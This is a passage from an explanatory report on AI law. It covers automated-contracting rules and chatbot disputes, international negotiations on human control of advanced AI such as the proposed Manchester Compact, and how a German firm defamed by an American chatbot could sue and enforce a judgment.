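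These rules would probably produce the results that the courts reached in two of the chatbot disputes. Air Canada should have expected customers to rely on its chatbot, and Moffatt could not have known that the answer about bereavement fares was wrong. Liang should have realised that no company would knowingly offer him money for catching its chatbot in a mistake. The Hangzhou court decided that an AI system cannot make a promise, whereas the outcome under the model law depends on what each side could have expected, which judges trained in either tradition can assess.

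The model law also does not affect national rules on how companies design and use automated systems, on what they must disclose, or on the legal consequences of an action once it has been attributed to someone. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote, recommends the text to all countries. More than 100 jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024).

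### "Human control" in Manchester and Shenzhen

Governments are now negotiating about a more dramatic risk, that people could lose control of advanced AI altogether. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

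- AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. The EU passed its AI Act first, then declared that the act would fulfil the EU's treaty obligations towards companies. Britain's approach gives it more freedom to compromise but leaves it without a statute to offer other countries as a model.

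Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the push needs the United States and China. Both have made similar statements about human oversight of AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

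"Involved" is a weaker word than "control". The reviewers who followed biased hiring recommendations, for example, were involved in every decision. Presidents Biden and Xi were more precise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over a specific decision, the use of nuclear weapons, though outsiders would still struggle to check that commitment.

The EU, the United States, Britain and China could all sign the same commitment to human control of powerful models in good faith, while each claims that a different institution provides it. In the EU, the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In the United States, control rests mainly with the company's own staff, although the bills before Congress would change that. Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model and warn ministers, but has no legal power to stop it. In China,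 regulators who answer to the Communist Party can take a service offline.

The compact would therefore have to specify who can stop a system, how quickly, and whether that person can do so without fear of punishment. It would also have to specify whom the "independent experts" must be independent of. A Chinese state laboratory may be independent of the company it inspects but not of the government, while an American auditor may be independent of the government but depend on the company for its fees. The answers would depend little on legal tradition, because these questions concern the relationship between companies and the state.

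### A German firm and an American chatbot

Suppose an American company's chatbot tells customers that a lift repair firm in Leipzig was convicted of faking safety certificates. The firm has never been prosecuted, and it loses two contracts.

A claimant harmed in Germany can sue a company from outside the EU there, because EU rules mostly leave such claims to national law and German courts accept cases about harm that occurs in Germany. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice let a businessman living in Germany sue the *New York Times* there over an online article that linked him to Russian organised crime.

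The court would probably apply German law. An EU regulation normally determines which country's law governs claims for harm, but it excludes defamation because the member states could not agree on a rule. Under the German rule, the firm may choose the law of the place where the harm occurred. If the judges followed the Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews, they would order the company to stop repeating the claim and could also award damages if the firm proved carelessness and loss.

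The hardest part would be enforcing the judgment in the United States. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law. The foreign court must also have had jurisdiction by American constitutional standards, and the judgment must be consistent with Section 230's protection for online services. The claimant has to prove all this, and a claimant who fails will usually have to pay the company's legal fees.

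German law would probably fail the first test, because a claimant there can get an order to stop without proving fault. The firm would then have to show that it would have won in America, which means proving carelessness a second time. Doing so would help it only with damages, because most states' laws on recognising foreign judgments cover awards of money, not orders to stop.

Congress passed the act mainly in reaction to England, not to keep out civil law. A Saudi businessman had won a libel case there against the American author Rachel Ehrenfeld over a book on the financing of terrorism, which had sold only 23 copies in England. In 2013 a federal appeals court used the act to refuse enforcement of a judgment from Nova Scotia, a common law province of Canada, against a blogger in Mississippi.

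Civil law countries also disagree with each other about speech. Spanish courts ordered the French newspaper *Le Monde* to pay Real Madrid €300,000 over an article that linked the football club to a doping doctor. In 2024 the CJEU ruled that French courts must refuse to enforce such a judgment if enforcement would manifestly infringe press freedom. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which makes it easier to enforce judgments abroad, excludes defamation.

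The firm's best option is to find a defendant in Europe. Many American technology companies serve European users through an Irish subsidiary. In 2017 the CJEU held that a company may sue over online defamation in the EU country where it does most of its business. The German judgment would then be enforceable in Ireland without any special procedure, despite the difference in legal tradition.

| Whom the firm sues, and where | What it has to prove | Where a judgment is useful |
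|---|---|---|
| The American company, in Germany | A damaging statement; also fault and loss for damages | Germany, if the company has assets there; seldom the United States |
| Its Irish subsidiary, in Germany, if it provides the chatbot | The same | Throughout the EU |
| The American company, in the United States | A false and damaging statement, fault and usually loss | The United States |

Physical injuries raise fewer difficulties. The SPEECH Act would not apply if the kitchen robot scalded its owner in Leipzig, and most American states enforce money judgments from fair foreign courts. German courts also enforce American awards of compensation. The owner may not need to go abroad, because the new Product Liability Directive also makes the importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. If there is neither, the company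 that stores and ships the product is liable.

A foreign company can offer a chatbot to German users without an importer. The AI Act requires most foreign makers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but that representative deals with regulators and does not have to compensate anyone.
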